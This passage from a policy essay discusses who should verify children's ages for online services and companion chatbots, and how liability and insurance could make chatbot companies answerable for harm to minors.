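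The case for putting the duty on devices comes largely from companies that would otherwise have to do the checking. *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026), from the Age Verification Providers Association, describes how a large network of adult sites has urged lawmakers to require Apple, Google and Microsoft to build age checks into their operating systems, in place of checks by the sites. The association opposes the proposal because its members sell checks to sites. The network has a reasonable point about enforcement, since three large companies are much easier to regulate than hundreds of small ones abroad. An allowlist on a minor's phone would also block a foreign companion app whose maker ignored American courts.

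Even if device makers take responsibility for blocking what a parent told them to block, chatbot companies should remain responsible for how they treat the children who get through.

The trade body wants checks at several layers. It argues that a check at the entrance to a shopping centre can't replace the one at the casino inside, and that a phone's settings don't show who is holding it. Both points are sound and matter for a 13-year-old on a shared tablet. But the trade body's account of the evidence needs care, because it describes the fall from 122 visits to eight among five British children as a fall in visits to non-compliant sites. Ofcom was counting visits to Pornhub, which had started checking ages.

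When protection has several layers, each company can blame another. The chatbot's maker would say that it relied on the phone, Apple would say that the child's father entered the wrong age, and the certifier would say that the chatbot had changed since the test. A family with medical bills shouldn't have to work out each party's share before anybody pays. Legislators could let the family recover full damages from the chatbot company, which could then claim contributions from any certifier, store or age checker whose carelessness helped cause the harm. New York already makes a company's affiliates jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid responsibility.

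Liability works only if the chatbot company can pay. Character.AI, the defendant in most of the known cases involving children, is bankrupt, and the winning bid for its platform was only about $32 million. In a bankruptcy, people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders, and a buyer often takes the assets free of most earlier claims. A smaller companion app might have no assets at all. Legislators could require companies that admit minors to carry liability insurance, as they require of drivers. Insurers would then have their own reason to ask how the age check works and who has tested the chatbot.
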